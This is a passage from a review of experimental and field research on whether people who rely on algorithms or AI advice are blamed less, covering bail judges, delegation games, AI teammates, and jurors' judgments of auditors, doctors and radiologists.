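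This is a theoretical result, and nobody has measured the extra costs in a real court. It also assumes that the judge has the right incentives when the algorithm makes no recommendation. Albright's judge does not, because people see only her failed releases. If she perceives a failed release as a cost of 9 when its true cost is 4, then without a recommendation she releases people only up to a 10% risk. A recommendation to release that lowered the cost she perceives to 4 would raise her limit to 20%, which is best for society. Protection from blame can therefore improve the decisions of an overcautious judge, just as a consultant's endorsement can help a timid manager make a necessary cut, but it can worsen the decisions of a judge who was already deciding well.

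### Judges who override

How much judges' reluctance to override matters depends on how good their overrides are. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had long used a risk assessment and often departed from it. The study compared each judge's rate of pretrial misconduct with the rate the algorithm alone would have produced while releasing the same share of defendants. Because the share is the same, a judge would do worse than the algorithm by picking the wrong people to release, but not simply by preferring to release more people.

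Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by comparing judges. The courts assign judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release people whom strict ones would detain, and the researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how the whole group would have behaved. The results were similar under several estimation methods.

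On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The version published in 2025 in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same main findings.

The better judges and the worse ones overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became stricter with other defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for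 a serious violent crime while on release. They detained more low-risk people, with no detectable fall in misconduct. Angelova and colleagues treat this as a failure to filter out noise, but fear of being responsible for the next such case would produce much the same pattern.

A second study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), tested the effect of scrutiny more directly by examining bail decisions around a competitive partisan election. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, compared with judges who were not on the ballot, and they returned to normal soon afterward. This fits the idea that overriding an algorithm is riskier for judges when more people are watching. But judges might become tougher before an election on any defendant who looks dangerous, with or without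 an algorithm, and those are mostly the defendants it recommends detaining.

Pretrial misconduct changed little, so Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively. The sample is small for testing this. According to the paper's appendix, 17 of the 55 judges were up for re-election, and they heard 9,513 of the 38,953 cases over 33 months. The algorithm recommended detention in a fifth of cases, or about 170 a quarter for these judges. Detaining an additional 10% of those defendants would have affected only 17 people a quarter, too few to shift the overall misconduct rate by much.

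The appendix also shows that most judges had little fear of going against the advice in ordinary times. They released 67% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, but detained only 12% of those it recommended releasing. If a failed release against advice were the worst outcome for a judge, one would expect the opposite pattern. Most of these judges seem to have thought the algorithm too strict and felt secure enough to override it until an election approached.

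### When the aid is better than the person

If nine judges in ten make worse choices than the algorithm, a judge who follows it to protect herself will usually serve the public better than if she had trusted her own judgment. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) reported a compatible result in a RAND study, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* Judges who usually followed advice to release freed more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, with no difference in recidivism. Stevenson, however, found that missed appearances and crime rose in Kentucky. Whether having fewer people in jail justified those increases is a question about values, which a more accurate checklist could not answer.

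Fear of blame also discourages skilled judges from overriding the algorithm. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 20 of every 100 cases, and each judge overrides it in 10. A skilled judge is right in 7 of those overrides and makes 16 errors in total, while an unskilled judge is right in 3 and makes 24. If one judge in ten is skilled, the average is 23.2 errors. If fear of blame stops all judges from overriding, each makes 20 errors. The average improves, but defendants who come before skilled judges are worse off. Angelova and colleagues suggest constraining the least skilled judges and learning from the best. Protection from blame does neither, because it gives judges who override well the same incentive to follow the algorithm as judges who do no better than chance.

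Kentucky also bears on whether people will delegate decisions only to an aid they think is better than they are. By Albright's estimate, judges had been using the risk levels in four cases out of five, yet they granted lenient bail to fewer than a third of defendants. The law then made the prediction easier to act on without making it more accurate, and judges moved some way toward it. Official backing therefore had an effect that the prediction alone did not, whether because it gave judges cover or because they respected the legislature. But there was reason to think the tool was accurate, since it was built from the state's own records and had been in use for years. Nobody has tested whether a legislature's endorsement would also move judges toward a tool they know to be worse than themselves.

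## Whether the public blames a person less for relying on a machine

Kentucky's bail records show that judges moved toward the legislature's recommendation, but not whether anyone would have blamed a judge less for following it. The model of the manager assumes such a reduction in blame. Experimenters can test for it by staging or describing a decision that goes wrong, varying what the decision-maker relied on, and letting people assign blame or punishment.

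### Passing blame to another person

Delegating a decision to another person gives well-documented protection from blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied a four-player game in which one player, the dictator, could divide a sum of money equally or unequally, or let another player choose the division. A recipient could then punish. Dictators could avoid punishment for an unequal division by letting the other player choose it, and this was a strong motive for delegating.

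People can shift blame to a delegate who has no power to make the outcome fair. Oexl and Grossman (2012) studied intermediaries who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Dictators who acted selfishly through such an intermediary were punished less, and earned more, than those who acted directly. Recipients punished the intermediary more than they did when the dictator had chosen the outcome. They did not do so when the intermediary could only start a random draw, which suggests that blame shifts most easily to someone who appears to be choosing.

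Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objected that these games might not measure blame, since players may not think an unequal division is wrong. He instead described a legislature that hands a policy decision to an agency, and asked people directly how much each was to blame. They blamed the legislature significantly less when it had delegated than when it had acted itself, even if the agency could not change the result.

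Having someone else announce an unfair decision does not always protect the person who made it. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announced an unfair division. Recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily when the spokesperson announced it, which Garofalo and Rott attribute to the way spokespersons delivered the news.

Unlike a human delegate, a machine has no pay to lose, and many people doubt that it can be guilty of anything. The philosopher John Danaher argues that people look for a culprit whenever they see harm, and that robots leave a "retribution gap" because there is nobody suitable to punish. People might respond by excusing the human on the grounds that the failure was not his fault. Or they might blame the nearest human even if he could not control the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person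 in that position a "moral crumple zone".

### Handing a puzzle to a machine

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this in 2019 with 149 people at a German university. Participants had five minutes to solve ten puzzles, each time picking which of four pictures completed a pattern. They then learned that they could delegate the task to either another participant or an algorithm, depending on their group. Each participant chose to submit either their own answers or the delegate's. The experimenters drew one of the ten submitted answers at random, and if it was right, a third person received extra money.

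The algorithm made as many mistakes as the people in the room, and participants saw a chart of its errors before choosing. The design therefore helps separate defensibility from accuracy, because greater accuracy can't explain any leniency.

Every participant also judged the person whose choice affected their pay, and could raise or lower that person's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. Participants entered an amount for each possible case without knowing which had happened, and only the amount for the case that had happened counted. On average, participants raised the person's pay in every case, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward.

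| Group and outcome | Reward for using own answers | Reward for delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Human delegate, good outcome | 20.28 | 20.94 |
| Human delegate, bad outcome | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| Machine delegate, good outcome | 23.78 | 27.00 |
| Machine delegate, bad outcome | 8.53 | 12.96 |

After a bad outcome, people who had delegated to the machine received 4.43 units more than people who had relied on their own answers, a significant difference (p = 0.041). Delegating to a human made no significant difference (p = 0.559). After good outcomes, neither type of delegation made a significant difference, so using the machine gave people some protection after failure without significantly reducing their credit for success.

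These amounts are small in euros but large enough to tempt a self-interested person. Someone whose own answers are right 90% of the time would earn an average reward of 22.3 units by relying on them. If the machine's only advantage is leniency after failure, she would earn the same by delegating to one that is right 86% of the time. Counting the extra reward after success, which was not significant, the machine would need to be right only 66% of the time. The participants did not seem to notice this incentive. About 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to a person, a difference that could be chance. Whether they delegated depended mainly on how many mistakes they thought they had made.

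The evidence for a special leniency toward machines is weaker than the two p-values suggest. Feier and colleagues tested each group separately and report no test of whether the machine's advantage differed from the human delegate's. The difference is about 3.5 units, and the published p-values imply a standard error of about 2.7, so it could easily be due to chance. The machine group also gave an extra 3.22 units for delegating after good outcomes, nearly as much as after bad ones, so people may have slightly preferred the choice of a machine whatever the outcome. Feier and colleagues call their result a first indication that others need to replicate.

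Outcomes mattered far more than delegation. Failing rather than succeeding left a person who used the machine 14.0 units worse off, and a person who used his own answers 15.3 units worse off, although luck decided which of the ten answers counted. In *Ain't blaming you*, Ismagilova and Ploner (2025) study the same tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, in an experiment where a principal delegates a risky financial decision to an agent. They are especially interested in choices assigned to a human or an algorithm. If the tendency is as strong in organizations as it was in the German laboratory, no decision aid will fully protect its user from blame, because people will still mind the failure itself.

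### A judge who followed the algorithm

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested the worry that officials can use algorithms to avoid blame, using a case much closer to Kentucky's. Respondents read about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone. In the others she gets advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both, and she either follows advice to grant probation or overrides advice to imprison the man. Respondents then rated each party's blame on a scale from 1 to 10.

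The researchers preregistered the hypotheses that following the algorithm would reduce blame and that overriding it would increase blame. The first study pooled two samples that matched the US population, one of 923 people and one of 1,842. Compared with a judge who decided alone, respondents blamed the judge more both when she followed the algorithm, by 9% of the scale, and when she overrode it, by about 6%. The difference between following and overriding was not significant, and neither was the difference between the algorithm and the probation officer. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge.

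Ozer and colleagues warn against making much of the increases, which were small and did not affect how likely respondents were to vote for the judge. In March 2022 they ran a second study with 1,423 people and only three versions: the judge decided alone, followed the algorithm or overrode it. The differences were in the same direction but smaller and no longer significant. Together, the studies suggest that the algorithm made little difference to blame, so relying on it would give a judge little protection.

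The second study also examined why respondents blamed the judge more for following the algorithm. Many who read that she had followed it thought she should have relied more on her own judgment, and those who thought so blamed her more. The researchers estimated that this view accounted for about two-thirds of the extra blame. In their comments, respondents often said that the judge ought to use her own judgment, one of them because judges "hold the office". On this view, following the algorithm is an abdication of duty. The statistical method behind the two-thirds estimate can easily give wrong results, because people who are inclined to blame judges may also be inclined to say that judges should think for themselves. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their estimate is not very robust. The wording of the versions with advice also differed in other ways from the version without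 it.

Suppose people blame the manager in the earlier model 60 out of 100 (an invented figure) for an error she makes alone. Adding the estimates from the first study gives 69 for an error made by following the aid and 66 for an error made by overriding it. If she is right 90% of the time, she would accept only an aid that is right more than 91% of the time. When she disagreed with its advice, she would follow it only if she thought it at least 51% likely to be right, compared with more than one third in the example where following an aid halved the blame. Public opinion of the kind Ozer and colleagues measured would therefore give her almost no reason to follow advice she thought was wrong.

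This makes it harder to explain the Kentucky judges' behavior by saying that they expected the public to blame them less. The explanation could still be right if judges overestimated how much the algorithm would protect them from blame, just as people in a laboratory could underestimate it. The legislature's backing may also have mattered. Respondents read that computer scientists and criminal justice experts had designed the algorithm, but not that the state had told judges to follow it. Both settings involve the error that judges fear most, releasing someone who then does harm. Ozer and colleagues did not test the opposite error, jailing someone who would have been harmless.

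### Sharing responsibility with an AI teammate

The surveys on the drunk driver predate ChatGPT, and people may see a chatbot that works alongside them differently from a risk score. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of whom people hold responsible when a person and an AI system work together and nobody can tell which of them made a mistake. The studies used 1,801 English-speaking participants recruited online. In every scenario, a person processes bank loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system, and an internal review later finds that the team has done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay.

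Participants divided 100 points of responsibility between a person and their teammate. They gave the person more points when the teammate was an AI system than when it was a human. The difference ranged from 7 points in the first study to about 14 points in one version of the second, and was usually around 10. It was about as large for a minor mistake that made another team work overtime correcting file numbers as it was for falsifying customers' financial information. It also appeared both when participants imagined being on the team and when they judged someone else.

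Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy, or how free each teammate seems to act. On their account, people see AI as an implementer constrained by its instructions, training data and guardrails, so they hold the human responsible as the one who could have questioned or overridden the output. In the second study, participants also divided autonomy points between the teammates, and gave the person about 70 when the teammate was AI and 53 when it was human. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect on responsibility. Participants also thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but neither this nor a feeling that AI threatened their own worth explained the effect.

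The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from similar questions asked in a row. Participants divided autonomy between the teammates right after dividing responsibility, using the same kind of slider, so some may have chosen answers that fitted their earlier ones. The researchers did not preregister the studies, which covered only banking. They expect the effect to reverse when an AI system has broad authority of its own or when the person has to follow a fixed procedure, but they have not tested this.

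The slider also limits what participants can express, since every point they take from the AI goes to the human. People who can rate each party separately often blame several at once, as Ozer's respondents did. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found the same in three studies of harmful decisions by AI systems, with 1,153 participants. People heavily blamed both the developers and the users, but they blamed the machine as much as the humans only if they thought it made sense to blame a machine. A simple explanation of the system's decision didn't change how much blame anyone received, but an openly discriminatory explanation raised the blame for developers and users. A user therefore gains little from being able to blame someone else if people are willing to blame everyone involved.

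One comparison in the fourth study suggests that people may expect more protection from blame than they get. Participants who imagined working with the AI themselves took 56 points of the responsibility, whereas those who read about someone called Jo in the same position gave Jo 64. People also judged themselves more leniently than Jo when the teammate was human, by about 10 points, so the effect is not specific to AI. But a manager who relies only on her own sense of what is fair is likely to underestimate how responsible others will hold her.

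### A lender who let the algorithm decide

The decisions discussed so far ended in harm. A study from the Dutch pension research network Netspar, *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), examines delegated decisions that benefit someone. It uses a version of the trust game, in which a lender decides whether to lend money and a borrower then decides whether to pay it back. Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision. They were even less likely to repay when the delegate was an algorithm rather than a human, although the money at stake and what the players could observe were the same. Borrowers explained that the lender had shown little effort or involvement. Lenders, however, were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person.

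A borrower has received a loan, so a low repayment looks more like a lack of gratitude than like blame. In the manager's model, this means that c′, the credit for a success owed to the aid, is lower than c. Feier and colleagues found no such loss of credit, perhaps because nobody expects personal attention from a stranger who solves puzzles. A lender who delegates gives up some of the goodwill that a personal decision would have brought. People lose this goodwill when they use an aid for decisions that nobody would have complained about.

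### Why the results differ

| Study | Who judges | What the machine does | Stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | People whose pay depends on the decision | Replaces the person's answers | Real money, a few euros | More reward than for a failure of one's own, but no clear difference from a human delegate |
| Ozer and colleagues | US survey respondents | Advises a judge | A described death | No less blame than for deciding alone, and possibly slightly more |
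| Nyilasy and colleagues | Online participants, as team members or observers | Works as a teammate | Described lending errors | About 10 points more responsibility than with a human teammate |
| *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* | Borrowers in the game | Decides whether to lend | Real money | Lower repayment than for a lender's own decision, or for a human delegate |

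The studies disagree partly because they compare relying on a machine with different alternatives. Feier and colleagues and Ozer and colleagues included someone who decided without help, which is the comparison a manager faces when she considers adopting an aid. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate only with a human one. Their participants still gave the AI between about 35 and 52 of the 100 points. Someone processing the loans alone would have had no teammate to share responsibility with, so the AI may have taken some off the person, though less than a colleague would have. Research by Bigman, Shank and their colleagues, which Feier and colleagues review, supports this possibility, finding that people assign less fault to humans who monitor AI than to humans who work without it. The 2026 paper is therefore good evidence that a machine protects a person less than a colleague does,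 but it does little to show that a machine gives no protection.

The results also don't divide by whether a study paid people or asked them to imagine a case, though that difference could matter, since it is easy to blame a fictional judge and 44 cents is trivial compared with a pedestrian's death. Hill used described cases and no payments, and still found that legislatures could shift blame. Borrowers with real money at stake punished delegation, or at least declined to reward it.

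The machine's role explains the pattern better. The puzzle solvers handed over the whole task, which the experiment's rules offered as a legitimate option, and had no further part in the result. The judge heard the advice, could have rejected it, and released the man under her own name. The bank employee also remained on the team, and participants seemed to hold it against her that she could have questioned the AI's output. People may therefore excuse someone who had no say in the decision, but not someone who had a say and went along with the machine.

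Handing over the whole decision is not enough to reduce blame, though, because the lenders in the trust game did that and lost by it. People probably also care whether the person owed them a judgment of her own. Nobody is owed a stranger's best effort at pattern puzzles, but a defendant or a victim's family has a claim on the judge. Borrowers seem to have felt something similar about a lender who did not bother to consider them. If people do care about this, an official who only has to apply a rule might be blamed less for using a machine, while a doctor or judge might not. The four experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this. A proper test would keep the harm and the machine the same and vary only whether the person was supposed to decide for herself.

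In a common arrangement, an AI system recommends a decision and a person signs it, so that a human remains accountable. These studies suggest that the public does blame the signer, even if she had little time to look at the case. If the explanation is right, an organization may protect its employees better by openly giving the decision to a machine, because then none of them appears to have failed to use her judgment. People could still blame whoever chose the machine.

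The people judging the decision-makers in these experiments were laboratory participants, survey respondents and online panel recruits. None was the decision-maker's superior, and they had no reason to protect the organization and no knowledge of how it worked. Their opinion matters to an elected judge or a bank with angry customers, but most managers answer first to a boss, an auditor or a board, and jurors have legal standards to apply. A superior who bought the system probably won't see using it as avoiding responsibility, and is likely to question an employee who ignores it.

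Ozer and colleagues found that respondents who trusted experts most put about 33% more blame on the judge who overrode the algorithm than respondents who trusted experts least. When the judge followed the algorithm, the most trusting blamed her about 17% less than the least trusting, though this link was not statistically significant. Only the minority who trusted experts most blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm more than one who had decided alone. In the first study, people who trusted algorithms more also tended to blame the judge less for following one, although the interval around that estimate narrowly included zero. Trust in AI may have risen or fallen since those surveys. A manager whose superiors think highly of the system could face a similar penalty for a failed override to the judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, while the general public would hardly care whether she had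 followed the advice.

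## How juries judge doctors and auditors who follow or override a machine

Members of the public blamed a fictional judge about equally whether or not she followed an algorithm. Jurors come from the same public, but when a patient sues a doctor or investors sue an auditor, they have to decide the narrower question of whether the defendant was negligent. A verdict against the defendant can mean heavy damages, so a decision that is easier to defend can save a doctor or auditor money.

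### A standard made of what peers do

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. Courts traditionally judge a breach by professional custom, so doctors must use the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have, which expert witnesses describe to the jury. Some American states now ask instead what a reasonable doctor would have done. Under either test, a bad result alone does not make the doctor liable. *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations* (Kadous, 2000) describes the same rule for auditors, who are responsible for investors' losses only if the audit fell below the standard of care.

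A widely used decision aid can become part of this standard. If most competent audit firms use the same checklist to look for fraud, its output is evidence of what a competent auditor would have concluded. An auditor who followed it can use it in her defense, and a plaintiff can use it against one who did not. Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993), in *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes*, observed that some firms had responded to a wave of lawsuits by adopting decision aids, so that their staff would keep to a "standard" the firms believed they could defend in court. They warned that a firm that adopted such a standard and then departed from it could face serious consequences. *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, an experiment with American judges, similarly started from the idea that judges would treat an aid developed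 by auditors as a sign of how auditors normally behave.

Jurors may not apply the standard of care as the law intends. Kadous found that the consequences of a failed audit can affect the standard to which jurors hold the auditor. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, noted that it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it.

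To measure how much following an aid protects a professional from liability and how much overriding it exposes her to liability, a study must compare cases where she followed the aid, overrode it, and had no aid. Several of the best-known studies don't include a case with no aid.

### Auditors who followed a reliable aid

Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) had jurors judge an audit failure in which the auditor had followed a decision aid, overridden it, or not used it. They also varied how reliable the aid was. When it was highly reliable, jurors held the auditor most responsible for overriding it and least responsible for following it, even though its recommendation had turned out to be wrong. When it was unreliable, using it made virtually no difference to how responsible jurors held the auditor.

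For reliable aids, this is the pattern that the model of the self-protecting manager requires. But the result for unreliable aids counts against the idea that any respectable-looking tool will protect the person who follows it, because these jurors were more lenient only when the aid deserved some trust. Rufus's *Effects of Decision-Aid Use on Evaluations of Tax Preparer Liability* reached a less comforting result with 226 qualified jurors who considered a lawsuit against a tax preparer. Following the aid reduced liability and overriding it increased liability, regardless of how reliable the aid was. In a real trial, the two sides would also argue over the aid's reliability, and jurors might never get a clear answer.

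Auditors seem to expect this protection. *Auditors decision aids* gave auditors a deliberately unrealistic recommendation, and they tended to defer to it when the risk of litigation and the risk of weak controls at the client were both high. Those who relied on it heavily had little confidence in their final decisions, but their comments suggested they believed that using the aid would help them defend those decisions in court. This is closer to direct evidence of defensive delegation than anything in the bail or pension research, because the experimenters knew the advice was poor and asked the auditors what they were thinking. But the auditors' low confidence doesn't show that they believed the advice was wrong. Accuracy also mattered to them, since they reported relying little on decision aids in their normal work, mainly because they were unsure how accurate the aids were and had not had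 refresher training.

The aids in the early studies were far simpler than current AI, and jurors two decades ago may have thought differently about software. Later experiments on AI in auditing give mixed results. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) studied audits in which software flags more unusual transactions than the auditors can follow up. Jurors found the auditors more negligent when AI, rather than members of the audit team, chose which ones to follow up. Libby and Witz (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, ran two experiments that varied whether a human auditor or AI carried out the procedures, and how careful the firm had been about its independence from the client. In a later summary, *Artificial Intelligence in Auditing*, they conclude that AI can reduce an audit firm's liability by making an apparent conflict of interest less damaging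 in jurors' eyes. A jury that suspects an auditor of favoring a client has less reason to suspect the software. The two results are compatible if AI helps a firm whose honesty is in doubt but hurts one whose staff seem to have handed over a judgment they should have made themselves.

Gies Business' *Study* (2025), a summary from the University of Illinois business school, reports that auditors rely more on algorithms that keep learning than on fixed ones when a task is hard to predict. Relying on an algorithm that keeps learning may be harder to defend later, since a jury would need to know how reliable it was at the time of the audit, and it may have changed since then.

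### Unusual advice about a cancer drug

Legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following AI, because a doctor who follows an AI system's unusual recommendation and harms the patient has departed from custom. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this in March 2020 with a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 passed the comprehension checks. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend drug doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying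 lower liability.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults and 1,358 German ones. They also recruited 248 German doctors in 2023 and 2024, because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. The table gives the average ratings.

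| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 American ratings, a doctor scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose given than if it had not, whether that dose was standard or unusual. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had agreed with it. Jurors thus seem to have given separate credit for following the machine and for following custom. A doctor with conventional advice could earn both by accepting it, but a doctor with unusual advice had to choose, and in 2020 following the machine was slightly safer.

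Participants gave similar answers when asked whether most doctors would have made the same decision. Lay jurors may therefore treat an AI recommendation as evidence of what is customary. Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI use became more common.

So far the evidence points the other way. In 2023 the AI's agreement raised American participants' ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in 2020, and the difference between accepting and rejecting unusual advice was no longer significant. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize, fairly, that the pattern lasted despite rapid changes in public views of AI, but the protection had become much smaller. They also changed the wording and explicitly asked participants to imagine themselves as jurors, so changing opinions may not explain the whole decline.

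The German doctors, who stand in for court experts, rated accepting unusual advice as highly as accepting standard advice. But they came from four university hospitals and may have been more open to new methods than the experts courts usually appoint.

Neither experiment included a doctor without AI, so neither can show whether following the advice lowers a doctor's risk of liability or rejecting it raises that risk. Tobia and colleagues point this out, and say their study gives hospitals no reason to avoid such systems. They also note that a doctor's risk depends on the chance of harm as well as on how jurors would react to it, so when she is confident that the machine is wrong, her own interest often doesn't conflict with the patient's.

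### Radiologists who missed what the AI saw

In a randomized study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues had more than 1,300 members of the public act as jurors in two invented lawsuits (Medicine@Brown, 2025). In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and in the other, a lung abnormality that proved to be cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions of the story. In one the radiologist had no AI, in another the AI also found nothing, and in a third the AI correctly found the abnormality. The other two added the AI's error rate. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

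2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, two summaries for medical readers, report the shares who sided with the patient:

| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
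| AI also found nothing, with its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Agreeing with the AI did not significantly protect the radiologist compared with having no AI (p = 0.33 for the bleed and 0.77 for the cancer). Disagreeing with it raised the share who sided with the patient by about 17 points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Bernstein told Medicine@Brown that if radiologists miss something the AI found, it "could be worse for them" than missing it without AI.

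When the AI had also found nothing, far fewer participants blamed the radiologist for missing the brain bleed if they learned that the AI missed an abnormality in only 1% of the scans it cleared. Bernstein's team suggests that jurors are more willing to forgive a human's mistakes after hearing that a machine makes them too. Jurors may also have thought that the scan must have been hard to read if such an accurate system missed the bleed. The second explanation would fit Lowe and colleagues' finding that following a decision aid protects auditors only if the aid is reliable.

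The effect on a self-protecting radiologist's decisions may be modest. Suppose the brain-bleed percentages measure the blame for a missed bleed, and needless further tests on a healthy patient bring 10 units of blame, an invented figure. Without AI, she orders the tests when she thinks the chance of a bleed is above 15%. Her threshold falls to 12% if the AI has flagged the scan and rises to 17% if the AI has cleared it. A jury would see only the few cases in which disagreeing with a flag had been a mistake, but half of the scans the AI flagged in the study were normal, so a radiologist who never dared to disagree would order many unnecessary tests.

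Radiologists may be able to regain some legal protection by reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded that it was normal. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it before and after. The lower figure is close to the 56% in the earlier study for a radiologist with no AI, although the samples differ. A second reading might catch some errors, but here it led to the same wrong answer and still made the radiologist look more careful. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal's news site, notes that nobody yet knows whether a double reading would help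 when the AI misses the abnormality too.

Participants in these experiments read a short description of a case on their own, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, but lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind, so jurors' views of AI can affect settlements too.

### When the machine cannot pay

A juror who thinks the machine was partly at fault cannot make it pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) examined what happens to the machine's share of the fault. The researchers recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree and taught them the legal meaning of fault. Each participant judged two of four cases involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants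 first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three.

Among participants who passed an attention check, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The AI received some fault in 97 of 389 judgments. In 71 of those 97 (73%), the company did not take on all of the AI's share in the second round, and some of it went to the victim, the user or both. That figure depends on the assumption that the company should take on the whole share. If the AI's share is instead removed and everyone else's grows in proportion, some of it goes to the victim and the user even if nobody has changed their mind about them. Measured against that more neutral baseline, blame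 shifted to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). Some of these shifts may only reflect people answering the same question inconsistently.

One participant in the manuscript case first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After the correction, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. Suppose the loss was $100,000 and each defendant pays only for its own share. The user would then owe $45,000 instead of $35,000, and the company would owe $30,000 instead of $40,000. Another participant who began with the same figures moved the AI's whole 15% to the company.

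None of the cases involved a doctor or an auditor. The closest was the leaked manuscript case, in which an editor gave an author's confidential work to an AI system. One participant wrote that the editor "chose not to do the job as editor and farmed out that labor". This resembles the complaint against the judge who relied on an algorithm, and a jury might make a similar complaint against an auditor.

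Who pays also depends on how the law divides damages. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full compensation from any defendant who is at fault. Nguyen and colleagues propose this rule for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. They found little sign that jurors would distort their findings to exploit it. After learning how such rules translate fault into money, participants changed their answers enough to cross a legal threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had learned simpler rules. The proposal would protect victims when a defendant cannot pay. It would also give careless professionals less protection, because one with good insurance could have to pay the software company's share too.

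## Why managers hand decisions to AI and why they hold back

Jurors and members of the public determine how much protection a decision aid gives. A manager has to guess beforehand, and may guess too high or too low. The participants in Feier and colleagues' puzzle experiment, for example, did not seem to anticipate that delegating to a machine would soften their punishment. Researchers therefore have to study the decision-makers themselves to learn why people delegate.

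### A bad forecast with an excuse attached

Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking* (2023), kept the advice the same and varied only the protection that came with it. They ran an online experiment with 143 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who each held a budget and supervised at least one person. The managers imagined running a business unit that makes walkers and decided how many to produce in the coming year. An adviser, described as either a human marketing expert or an AI system, recommended a figure that the managers could adjust. Their pay included a tiny share of the unit's profit, which fell with each walker they produced above or below the right number.

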